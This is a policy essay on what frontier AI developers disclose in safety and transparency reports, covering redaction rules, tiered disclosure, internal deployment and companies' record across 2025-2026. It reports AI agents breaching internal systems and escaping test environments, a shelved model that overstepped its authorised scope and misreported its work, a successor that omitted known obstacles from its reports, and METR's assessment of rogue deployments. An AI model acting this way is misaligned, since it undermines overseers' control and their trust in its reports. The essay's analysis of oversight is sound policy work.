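Some details would help attackers directly. If a company published the exact instructions it gives a classifier, an attacker could build a copy and practise on it until a disguised request got through. Researchers call such details information hazards. They also worry about attention hazards, where a report gives someone a new idea for misusing a model.

Other details are valuable to competitors. Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Competitors can also train their own models on a model's answers, which is called distillation. Fable 5's classifiers are also meant to detect distillation, and a competitor who knew exactly how they worked could evade them more easily.

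But secrecy is not always good protection. Encryption is designed to work even if attackers know the method, as long as they don't have the key, so a company gives away little by disclosing that it encrypts its weights. Keeping a fault secret can also leave other developers exposed to it. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. By combining them with a method of hijacking the agent, CAISI built an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI worked with the testers on the faults and then described the attack in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which let other developers check their own products.

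A company can settle most cases by comparing the harm from publishing a detail with what readers lose without it.

| Information | Harm from publishing it | Loss to readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers considered, hours of testing, share of attacks that worked | Low | High: they can't judge the safeguards |
| Main findings of an outside security review | Low once the company has fixed the faults | High: they have little other evidence on theft |
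| How testers drew out the model's full ability | Moderate: useful to attackers and rivals | High: a low score may reflect weak testing |
| A detailed account of how an attack could unfold | High | Moderate: they need at least an outline to judge whether the tests fit the danger |
| Dangerous test questions and answers | High | Moderate: one harmless example shows the type |
| Classifier instructions and settings | High | Low if the company reports how well the classifiers work |
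| A working jailbreak | High until the company fixes it | Low if the company discloses that it exists and how serious it is |
| Where the company stores the weights | High | Low |
| Model size, architecture and training methods | Mainly commercial | Usually low for catastrophic risk |

Elicitation methods are the hardest case when deciding what a report may leave out. Experts need to know the methods to interpret a score, but attackers could use them to get more help from the model, and rivals could use them to improve their products.

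### What the redaction rules allow

California lets a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. It must also keep the removed information for five years. The New York State Senate adopted almost the same wording.

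A good explanation might read, "We removed two paragraphs on how we prompted the model in the biology tests, because they would help an attacker." Experts would know what was missing and what to ask about. But the company makes the first decision about what is necessary, and neither rule requires it to weigh a trade secret against the public's interest in knowing. The Seoul pledges of 2024 included such a test.

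A larger gap is that companies have to explain only what they redact. The laws require no more than summaries, so a company can leave a detail out of its report from the start. It doesn't have to explain the omission as long as the remaining text is not misleading, and the redaction rule doesn't require it to keep a fuller version. This gives companies a reason to write less, because they would have to justify blacking out ten pages of a 100-page report but not publishing only three sentences in the first place.

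Neither rule requires a company to show anyone the unredacted original. New York's first version was stricter, at least for the safety framework, which it called a safety and security protocol. It would have required developers to make unredacted copies available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It would also have required them to keep a copy for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The 2026 amendment replaced these provisions, and under the current rule the five years could end while people are still using the model.

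In the EU, the AI Office receives the full Model Report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. For example, US law might classify the results of an American company's tests of its model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Signatories must also keep detailed descriptions of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and provide them if the office asks. Officials can therefore notice a misleading omission much more easily than American officials can. But holding every leading developer's security plans also makes the office an attractive target for spies.

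The European public gets less help than officials do in seeing what a report leaves out. A company can remove sensitive material from the published summary. Unlike California, the Code doesn't require the company to mark or explain the cuts.

### Different versions for different readers

A regulator's copy and a public copy are a simple form of tiered disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, proposes three tiers for tests of biological risk:

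- **Public:** the research question, the general method, the models tested, a harmless example, the main results and the study's limits
- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers: full accounts of how an attack might unfold, detailed methods, elicitation and a close interpretation of the results
- **Private:** weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, details of training data and private test sets, which only the developer and others responsible for managing the risk would see

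The Forum suggests that a company disclose a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

The public tier would contain more than many companies disclosed in 2025, including an example question. But the Forum would give only trusted networks the detailed interpretation of results, in which a company explains why a score supports its conclusion. The public could see the score and the overall risk level but not the reasoning that connects them. Many of the Forum's experts wanted companies to describe their elicitation publicly, but there was too little consensus, so the Forum suggests that companies might disclose only the hours they spent and the general approach, such as giving the model tools.

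Some experts told the Forum that a company should disclose more when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check that claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, the company might publish little beyond the level of risk. Withholding details of the test makes sense in that case, since a detailed account of a dangerous ability would help an attacker more than an account of its absence. But once a model has the ability, the case for release depends on its safeguards, so the company should publish more about how well they work.

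The middle tier's usefulness also depends on who chooses its members. If companies do, they may include business partners and leave out their most persistent critics. Readers outside the tier could not tell whether anyone inside it had objected.

McCaslin and colleagues want an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, to vouch for withheld details. This could partly solve the problem, especially if the body said whether the missing material changes the report's conclusions. In the earlier biology example, suppose the company published the 62% score and redacted the paragraph on the methods that raised it to 74%. A reviewer could confirm that the paragraph contained only instructions for prompting the model, or warn that it also contained a result above the company's threshold. Neither statement would help an attacker, but the warning would change how readers interpreted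 the report.

The reviewer should also say whether it thought any redaction went further than necessary. It needs access to the underlying test records as well as the unredacted report, because a company could have left a bad result out of both versions. It must also be free to publish an unfavourable statement. METR was able to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted key findings from its November 2026 assessment, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. California and New York let a company publish a redacted report with no outside statement.

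## Which models and moments the reports miss

Rules on contents and redactions matter only once a company owes a report. Under the state laws, a company owes one when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. It may have tested and used the model for months before then, and if it never deploys the model, these laws require no report.

### What counts as deployment

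In wording close to California's, the New York State Senate defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

| Event | Deployment? |
|---|---|
| A hospital buys access to the model | Yes |
| The developer puts the weights online for anyone to download | Yes |
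| An outside laboratory tests the model for dangerous abilities | No |
| A contractor helps to train the model | No |
| The developer's own engineers use the model to write code | No |
| Twenty partner companies try the model in their own work before general release | Probably, unless evaluation is the main purpose |

Without the exception for evaluation, a company would have to publish its report before outside testers could contribute to it. But a company that wanted to postpone its report could describe a long preview as an evaluation, because preview partners tell the developer what goes wrong while using the model for their own work.

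In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) the same day and the full *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) 13 days later.

### A report on release day

A company may publish its report when it releases the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its system card on the same day, 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI started with a limited set of organisations and promised ChatGPT subscribers access "in the coming days", so most customers had to wait a little longer for the model.

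On 7 August OpenAI warned the public that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But the transparency report was not due until release, so for 27 days outsiders had the company's tentative conclusion without the test results they would have needed to question it.

OpenAI also changed the card after release, according to its change log. On 9 September it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. On 22 September it corrected the model's results on a health test that it had set up wrongly. If OpenAI had published a draft two weeks before release, it might have caught some of these problems before customers relied on the model. The drawbacks of an early draft are that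 the model may still change and rivals learn what is coming. A company could reduce these drawbacks by publishing only its main risk findings early.

### Small updates and new tools

Developers keep changing a model after they release it, and the state laws let them decide which changes are large enough to report. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides. A company below the revenue threshold must also report substantially modified versions, but it doesn't need a framework, so readers of its reports may not know which changes it counts as substantial.

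Suppose the company in the earlier biology example calls an update substantial if it raises the model's score by at least five points over the version it replaces. Three updates of four points each would take the score from 62% to 74%, past the company's threshold of 70%, without a new report. The company might not notice each gain, because four points on a 100-question test is hard to tell from luck. It could avoid the problem by comparing each update with the last version it reported on, not the last version it released.

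OpenAI has reported several fairly modest changes. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update to two smaller models, and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. This is much better than not reporting the changes, but a reader who wants to know the current risk has to piece it together from several documents.

New tools are a harder case because the model may not change. In late September, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works all day for a user has far more opportunities to do damage than the same model answering questions in a chat window. But the duty to report applies only to new or modified models, so a company could argue that a new product built on an old model needs no report.

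A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer before answering. In its report on the August changes to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it tests capabilities at the maximum reasoning effort to find an upper bound. Those tests cover later increases in reasoning effort up to that maximum, but not beyond it.

### Use inside the company

A developer's own staff are usually the first to use a powerful new model for practical work. They may have it write code, run experiments or produce training data for its successor. This work can give the model access to the company's most sensitive systems, and the company does not have to publish a transparency report on the model before using it this way.

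Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened before release, so a report due on release day could only describe them afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached internal systems during testing and hacked into Hugging Face, and that Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes from restricted test environments. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, OpenAI's incidents came largely from its own evaluations, not from customers.

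OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in sealed-off environments, practical use by employees, and release to outsiders. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The state laws require a public report only at the third stage.

Some companies describe the earlier stages in their system cards anyway. In the internal deployment section of Astra's card, OpenAI reports that it encrypted saved versions of the model, required alignment tests before internal use, and restricted access for an initial period. It also monitored all work in which the model used tools, with alerts to staff who could stop it. Readers learned this on 3 September, when OpenAI was already working on later versions. On 28 August, it had restarted a large training run that it had paused after the Hugging Face incident.

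The November card for GPT-6.2 leaves open whether an unreleased OpenAI model had already met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-6.2 Astra as its "first externally released model" to meet that threshold, which would be accurate either way. Anthropic may never have to publish a transparency report for its unreleased "Model 2". The public knows about that model because Anthropic chose to cover it in its August risk report.

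### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was less inclined than its predecessors to give up when a task became difficult, but it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original press report did not identify those evaluations.

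OpenAI did not deploy the model, so it did not have to publish a transparency report on it. Companies therefore have to report publicly on models that pass their tests but might never do so for models that fail. This is defensible if the reports are meant only to inform customers, who can't use a withheld model. But it is a serious gap for anyone trying to judge the tests or later models.

If a company trains five unsafe versions of a model, and each has an independent 20% chance of passing the safety tests by luck, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The company might sincerely believe it had fixed the problem and publish a report on the version that passed. A reader who didn't know about the failed versions would trust that result far too much.

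The failed model's results also matter because OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1. Readers would need all three models' scores on the same tests to judge whether OpenAI had reduced the fault or accepted more of it.

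Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that it was left to the company. OpenAI stood to lose customers to Anthropic by waiting, and he doubts that every competitor would accept that. A duty to report failed models would still leave the decision to companies, and it might make some of them less willing to look for faults. A short notice of which tests a model failed, and by how much, would be less likely to discourage them than a full system card.

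### What officials learn in confidence

The state laws partly cover internal use by requiring reports that the public does not see. According to the California Office of Emergency Services page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a large frontier developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies in writing. Companies submit the summaries through a confidential portal.

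New York has almost the same rule, but the state's new AI office has to agree to any schedule other than every three months. The summaries on internal use are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, though the office may pass them to other government bodies, such as the attorney general. From 2028 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about serious incidents, but it doesn't have to include anything from the summaries.

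OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face incident in July, warned about Astra's abilities in August and released the model on 3 September. With three months between summaries, an official who received one at the end of June might not have received the next until after the release. Both states require faster reports of critical safety incidents, but a worrying test result may not count as one.

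The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk. If OpenAI kept using GPT-6.1 Astra internally, it would have to summarise any assessment it made of the catastrophic risk from that use. It might not have to mention that the model misled users about ordinary work. ITPro reported that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally.

The EU Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) covers a longer period than the state laws, calling for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including development before it reaches the market. Companies run lighter tests at "trigger points" that they choose and justify in their frameworks, such as a certain amount of training or wider access for users. The Code also addresses tools more directly than the state laws do. Companies should consider the computing power available when people use the model and other software that might foreseeably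 incorporate it.

When the company's justification for a release no longer holds, it must carry out a new full risk assessment and update the Model Report. The six-month update rule for the most capable models helps with gradual change, since it can apply even when no single update was large. But a company can release a successor in less than three months, so a six-month interval is slow.

A company that uses the full permitted delay of 15 business days could have a model on sale for three weeks before the AI Office receives the full Model Report. Officials should at least have the company's framework by then, because the company must confirm it two weeks before placing the model on the market and share it within five business days after that. The framework must include estimates of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, so officials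 get some notice before such a model exists.

A Model Report must also describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But a company prepares the report for a model it is placing on the market, so a shelved model like GPT-6.1 Astra would not need one.

### Reports on a whole company

An alternative is to report at regular intervals on everything a company is running, whether or not it plans a release. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in an assessment covering the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

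Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each company also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report that they had no right to veto.

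METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents were capable of this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. It expected that making them robust would become substantially easier in the following months.

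No state transparency report would have covered this question for four companies at once, or for unreleased models. But METR says it did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information, and METR noted this only if it judged the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment.

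METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good relations with the companies it examines. A legal duty for companies to take part would reduce that dependence. The report's information was about two months old when it came out in May, which matters because METR expected the risk to grow quickly. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) proposes 15 questions that companies could answer in regular reports on internal use. The questions cover the models' capabilities, uses and safeguards, and the rules for staff. The paper includes any model that does work affecting the company's research or core systems, even if customers can use it too. A definition limited to unreleased models would drop a model from the report on the day of its release, even though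 the company might still be using it to help build its successor.

They would give priority to four questions, which they think offer large benefits at little cost:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

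Answers to the last question could be especially informative. If a company reported that experts had reviewed 90% of changes in one quarter and 40% two quarters later, readers would know that human oversight was shrinking, while competitors would learn almost nothing about how it trains its models.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its internal models changes significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. Some figures could do harm if published. For example, if a company disclosed a sudden rise in the share of computing power it devotes to its internal models, rivals might speed up their own research. Much of the work of reporting would overlap with preparing the confidential summaries that California and New York already require.

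The proposal has no precise test for a "significant" change, so companies would again have to decide for themselves when to report. Readers would also be less able to check reports on internal models than reports on released models, which anyone can try. Charnock and colleagues accept that a company could understate the risks from its internal models if nobody outside could examine them, and point to METR's pilot as one way to give outsiders access.

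## What companies published voluntarily, and what changed when the law applied

Until January 2026, an American company that released a model without a safety report, or published one weeks late, broke at most a voluntary pledge. Three of the best-known models of 2025 were released this way. Other system cards that year, some from the same companies, contained far more than any state law now requires. Large developers have since reported more regularly, but much of that change began before California's law applied.

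### Late and missing reports in 2025

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public as a "preview" in March 2025 without a model card, then published a six-page card three weeks later, on 16 April. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that Google would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the family became generally available. The longer report followed in late June.

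In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), a Google spokesperson said it was "inaccurate" to suggest the company had broken its commitments. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the model's card "meager". He thought Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or was now withholding results until the model was available to all users.

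In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledges (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that testers including Britain's AISI had examined Gemini 2.5. The dispute was partly about whether a preview counts as a release. California's definition of deployment would mostly settle that question, because it probably covers a preview that customers can use for their own work.

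OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without publishing a safety report. AllSides (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, beat it on many benchmarks, but OpenAI also advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's safety evaluation of GPT-4o had found that the model could pose some risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would have considered it unsafe to release. Kahn and Nolan point out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had passed that level. Under the state laws' computing threshold, OpenAI could not give the same reason today. It could still say that a model fell below the threshold, and outsiders would struggle to check.

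xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a report, and gave no explanation. It did not answer questions from Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results.

Those results appeared in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored 60% through xAI's developer interface and 71% in its consumer app, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI had added filters against biological and chemical weapons and judged the overall risk low. It did not say when it switched the filters on, so readers can't tell whether they were working on release day. A report on release day is meant to disclose this kind of finding.

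### Voluntary reports that exceeded the later minimum

OpenAI published a system card for o3 and o4-mini within a day of releasing them, in the same week that it declined to write one for GPT-4.1. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that neither model reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement.

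Later cards covered more topics. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed recent documents from five leading developers and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 card described attacks by several outside organisations and tests for deception. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 included studies of the model's internal workings and an assessment of its welfare. The eleven items in the state laws require none of this. Even xAI's first card, which came late, compared the model's scores with those of human experts, which California doesn't require either.

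The EU's Code also built on existing practice, though in much more detail. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) compared the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety and security measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. Most of the Code's ideas were therefore hardly new to the industry, although a relevant passage may promise much less than the measure requires.

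### How much companies disclosed

We can learn little about the whole field from a few good cards. Mamirov and colleagues also examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needed. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, about 60% mentioned bias, and only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. According to the study, coverage of safety-critical categories often fell below half, but interpretability is the only category below half among the percentages it gives. The larger problem was that many cards mentioned safety tests without giving details.

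The cards were also hard to compare because they used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model. As with Mahule's sample from the same site, few of these cards resemble frontier safety reports.

In a second exercise, Mamirov and colleagues had three language models search public documents and vote on how completely developers had described 50 models. Deceptive behaviour was the worst-covered topic, with developers losing 148 of the 200 available points (four per model). xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored highest overall, at around 80%.

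xAI came joint last in another ranking the same year. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and gave xAI 14 points, level with the image company Midjourney. The two studies measured different things. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluation and critical risks, while 34 of the index's 100 indicators concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. The index also scored Grok 3, which xAI released before it had published any model card.

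The average score in the index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, because the researchers changed the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them stricter. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report when asked dropped from 74% to 30%.

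Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. If so, a legal minimum would mostly affect the lowest-scoring companies and change little at these five.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a German study, gives a first indication of whether companies that signed the EU Code document their models better. It scored 39 models on 21 questions, with a maximum of 42 points. Models from signatories averaged 27.6 and the others 26.3, a difference *MÖVE* calls marginal. Nearly all of it came from documents on how customers may use the model, which companies that sell access need anyway. Signatories did worse on training data and energy use.

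This is weak evidence for or against the Code. The 18 signatory models came from only four companies, and some of the models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2, were released long before the Code existed. The questions also concerned general documentation, and much of the safety information the Code requires goes to the AI Office, so the study could not have covered it.

### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

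A company can also change what it must disclose by rewriting its safety framework, because the summaries California requires cover only the assessments that the framework calls for. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks. He traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions and checked whether each company's own account of a revision identified the material changes.

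Suppose a company changes "an outside laboratory will repeat our biology tests" to "an outside laboratory may repeat our biology tests" and announces only that it has updated its rules on outside testing. Readers learn that the rules changed but not that the promise became weaker. Zhu's strict measure counts such a change as silent, while his lenient measure does not.

Companies made 64% of material changes silently on the strict measure (confidence interval 59% to 69%) and 30% on the lenient one. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings (70% compared with 52%).

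An AI model did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries. Further AI runs tested the coding, but no second person coded the documents independently, so the exact percentages could shift. The gap between the strict and lenient figures is a better guide to the uncertainty than the confidence interval, which accounts only for random variation.

Companies differed widely in how they documented changes to their frameworks. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with each revision of its main framework since version 2.2, so readers can see every altered word. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework includes a list of changes for four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list against them. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

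California now requires a company to justify a material change, but not to list the changes. A company could give a sincere reason for revising its rules on outside testing and still leave readers to find out for themselves that the new version uses a weaker verb. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each change, which would take them little work because they already have both versions.

### OpenAI's reports before and after January 2026

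The timing of OpenAI's cards for its leading models hardly changed. The company published the o3 card within a day of the model's release in 2025 and the GPT-6 Astra card on release day in 2026. Page counts are a poor measure of how much OpenAI discloses, because it now spreads information about a model across cards, addenda and appendices.

The risk results became more informative. Unlike the o3 card, the Astra card gave an indicative threshold for each of its main tests of laboratory skill. The GPT-5 card had already included outside testing in 2025. In the Astra card, readers could compare SecureBio's own virology result with OpenAI's.

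The law requires none of this detail, but Stein-Perlman and the STREAM standard had called for it in 2025, so expert criticism is a more plausible cause than the statute.

The law may have had more influence on which models get a report. OpenAI published nothing on GPT-4.1, but in 2026 it reported on fairly modest updates and issued a separate card even for a family of voice models (OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026)). It had started reporting on such updates earlier, though. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covered a moderate update, relying largely on the safeguards described for GPT-5.

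Google also improved before it had to. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the Gemini 3 Pro card as last updated on 18 November 2025, the day the model came out, without the earlier three-week wait.

### xAI's reports before and after January 2026

xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, is the better test of whether a law can improve weak reporting. Its change of habit also came early. It issued xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November. On 30 December, two days before California's law applied, it updated xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) and declared that it complied with that law.

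The table compares Grok 4 with two models from the summer of 2026. Information on the newer models comes from SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

| | Grok 4, 2025 | Grok 4.5 and 4.6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the card | Six weeks after release | Six days after release (4.5) |
| Length | 8 pages, mostly on safety | 40 pages, about 21 on abilities and 11 on safety (4.6) |
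| Virology test | 60% or 71%, with experts at 22.1% | 65.5% (4.5) and 67.4% (4.6), with no expert score |
| Dishonest answers under pressure | 43% | 1.9%, with more lenient scoring (4.6) |
| Outside tests of hacking ability | Yes, testers not named | Yes, testers not named (4.6) |

The timing improved but may still have been too late. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026), but dated the card 14 July. California requires the report by the time of release. The card alone doesn't establish whether SpaceXAI broke the law, because the company may have published the required information elsewhere on 8 July, or the model may fall below the computing threshold.

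The longer card is less useful on biology. In 2025 xAI called biology its area of highest concern and gave the expert scores behind that concern. A year later the company described a similar virology result for Grok 4.5 as "sub-threshold", without giving the threshold. OpenAI uses an indicative threshold of 31% on what appears to be the same test, and Grok 4.5 scored more than twice that. SpaceXAI might reasonably base its threshold on something other than a written test, such as how often the model answers dangerous requests. But it needed to explain this, because readers would otherwise take "sub-threshold" to mean a low score.

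The honesty figures are easy to misread in a similar way. The reported rate of lying fell from 43% to 1.9%, but SpaceXAI also changed the scoring so that answers in which the model was obviously playing a role no longer count as lies. Some of the improvement may be real, but the cards don't show how much. The company could have made the figures comparable by scoring one model both ways.

Neither of the summer cards has a section on manipulation, which xAI had assessed earlier. xAI tested Grok 4's ability to manipulate another AI model into saying a codeword, and its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, still assessed harmful manipulation. The legal definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation.

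### Chinese developers

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 reasoning model, scored 32 on the 2025 transparency index, which was below the average but more than twice xAI's score. Alibaba scored 26. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave failing grades to DeepSeek and Zhipu, another Chinese company. The institute cautions that it grades companies partly on self-governance and public information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI.

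The American thresholds don't exempt foreign companies. Putting weights online counts as deployment, so a Chinese developer that offered Americans a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would apparently have to publish a transparency report, though New York also requires a link to the state. Alibaba would probably have to publish the full version, because the group's revenue is far above $500 million. A smaller company such as DeepSeek might have to publish only the seven basic facts.

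The duty may be hard to apply. Wan and colleagues found that computing power was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, so a state official might not know which Chinese models exceed the law's computing threshold. Collecting a penalty from a company with no American office or assets would be even harder. The EU's threshold is lower, so its rules are likely to cover more of these models.

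### Whether the law raised the weakest reports

Supporters of the law expected it to help most with companies that had disclosed the least. xAI partly fits this expectation. It went from publishing no report at release to publishing one within a week, and its reports grew from eight pages to 40. But xAI published its first card after weeks of public criticism and before Newsom signed SB 53. It also signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, so it had more than one reason to start writing reports.

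The law's clearest contribution is probably to make it harder for developers to stop publishing reports. In 2025 OpenAI could decide that GPT-4.1 didn't need one, but a large developer that made the same decision about a covered model would now break the law. This matters even if the reports don't improve, because voluntary disclosure can decline. Several companies' scores in the transparency index fell in 2025.

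### Whether the minimum becomes a maximum

Critics fear that a legal minimum will make the best reports less detailed. Before the law, a company that wanted a reputation for openness had to match its rivals' most detailed reports, but now it can publish a few sentences on catastrophic risk and call them compliant. Extra detail also carries some legal risk, because California bans misleading statements and a longer report contains more statements to defend.

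In the law's first eleven months, leading companies published far more than the four summaries it requires. Examples include OpenAI's Astra card, Anthropic's system cards and Anthropic's 186-page risk report. Reputation and customers' demands evidently still give these companies reasons to publish. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith also reduces the risk of saying too much.

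It is harder to dismiss the possibility that companies will keep publishing long reports but gradually drop the parts that the law doesn't require and that reflect badly on them. SpaceXAI's missing expert scores and manipulation tests fit this pattern, but its April card came out under the same law and still covered manipulation. Companies evidently drop topics for other reasons too, since OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks in its framework in April 2025, months before any such law passed.

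The frameworks give them plenty of room to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that adopted the strongest of the twelve frameworks' commitments on each criterion would score 54%. A developer could therefore have a framework to follow and still fall well below its rivals' best practice.

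xAI has sued to block a separate California law that requires only summaries of training data, arguing that the law exposes trade secrets and compels speech (Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). If xAI wins on the speech argument, others might challenge mandatory safety reports as well.

### What a before-and-after comparison cannot show

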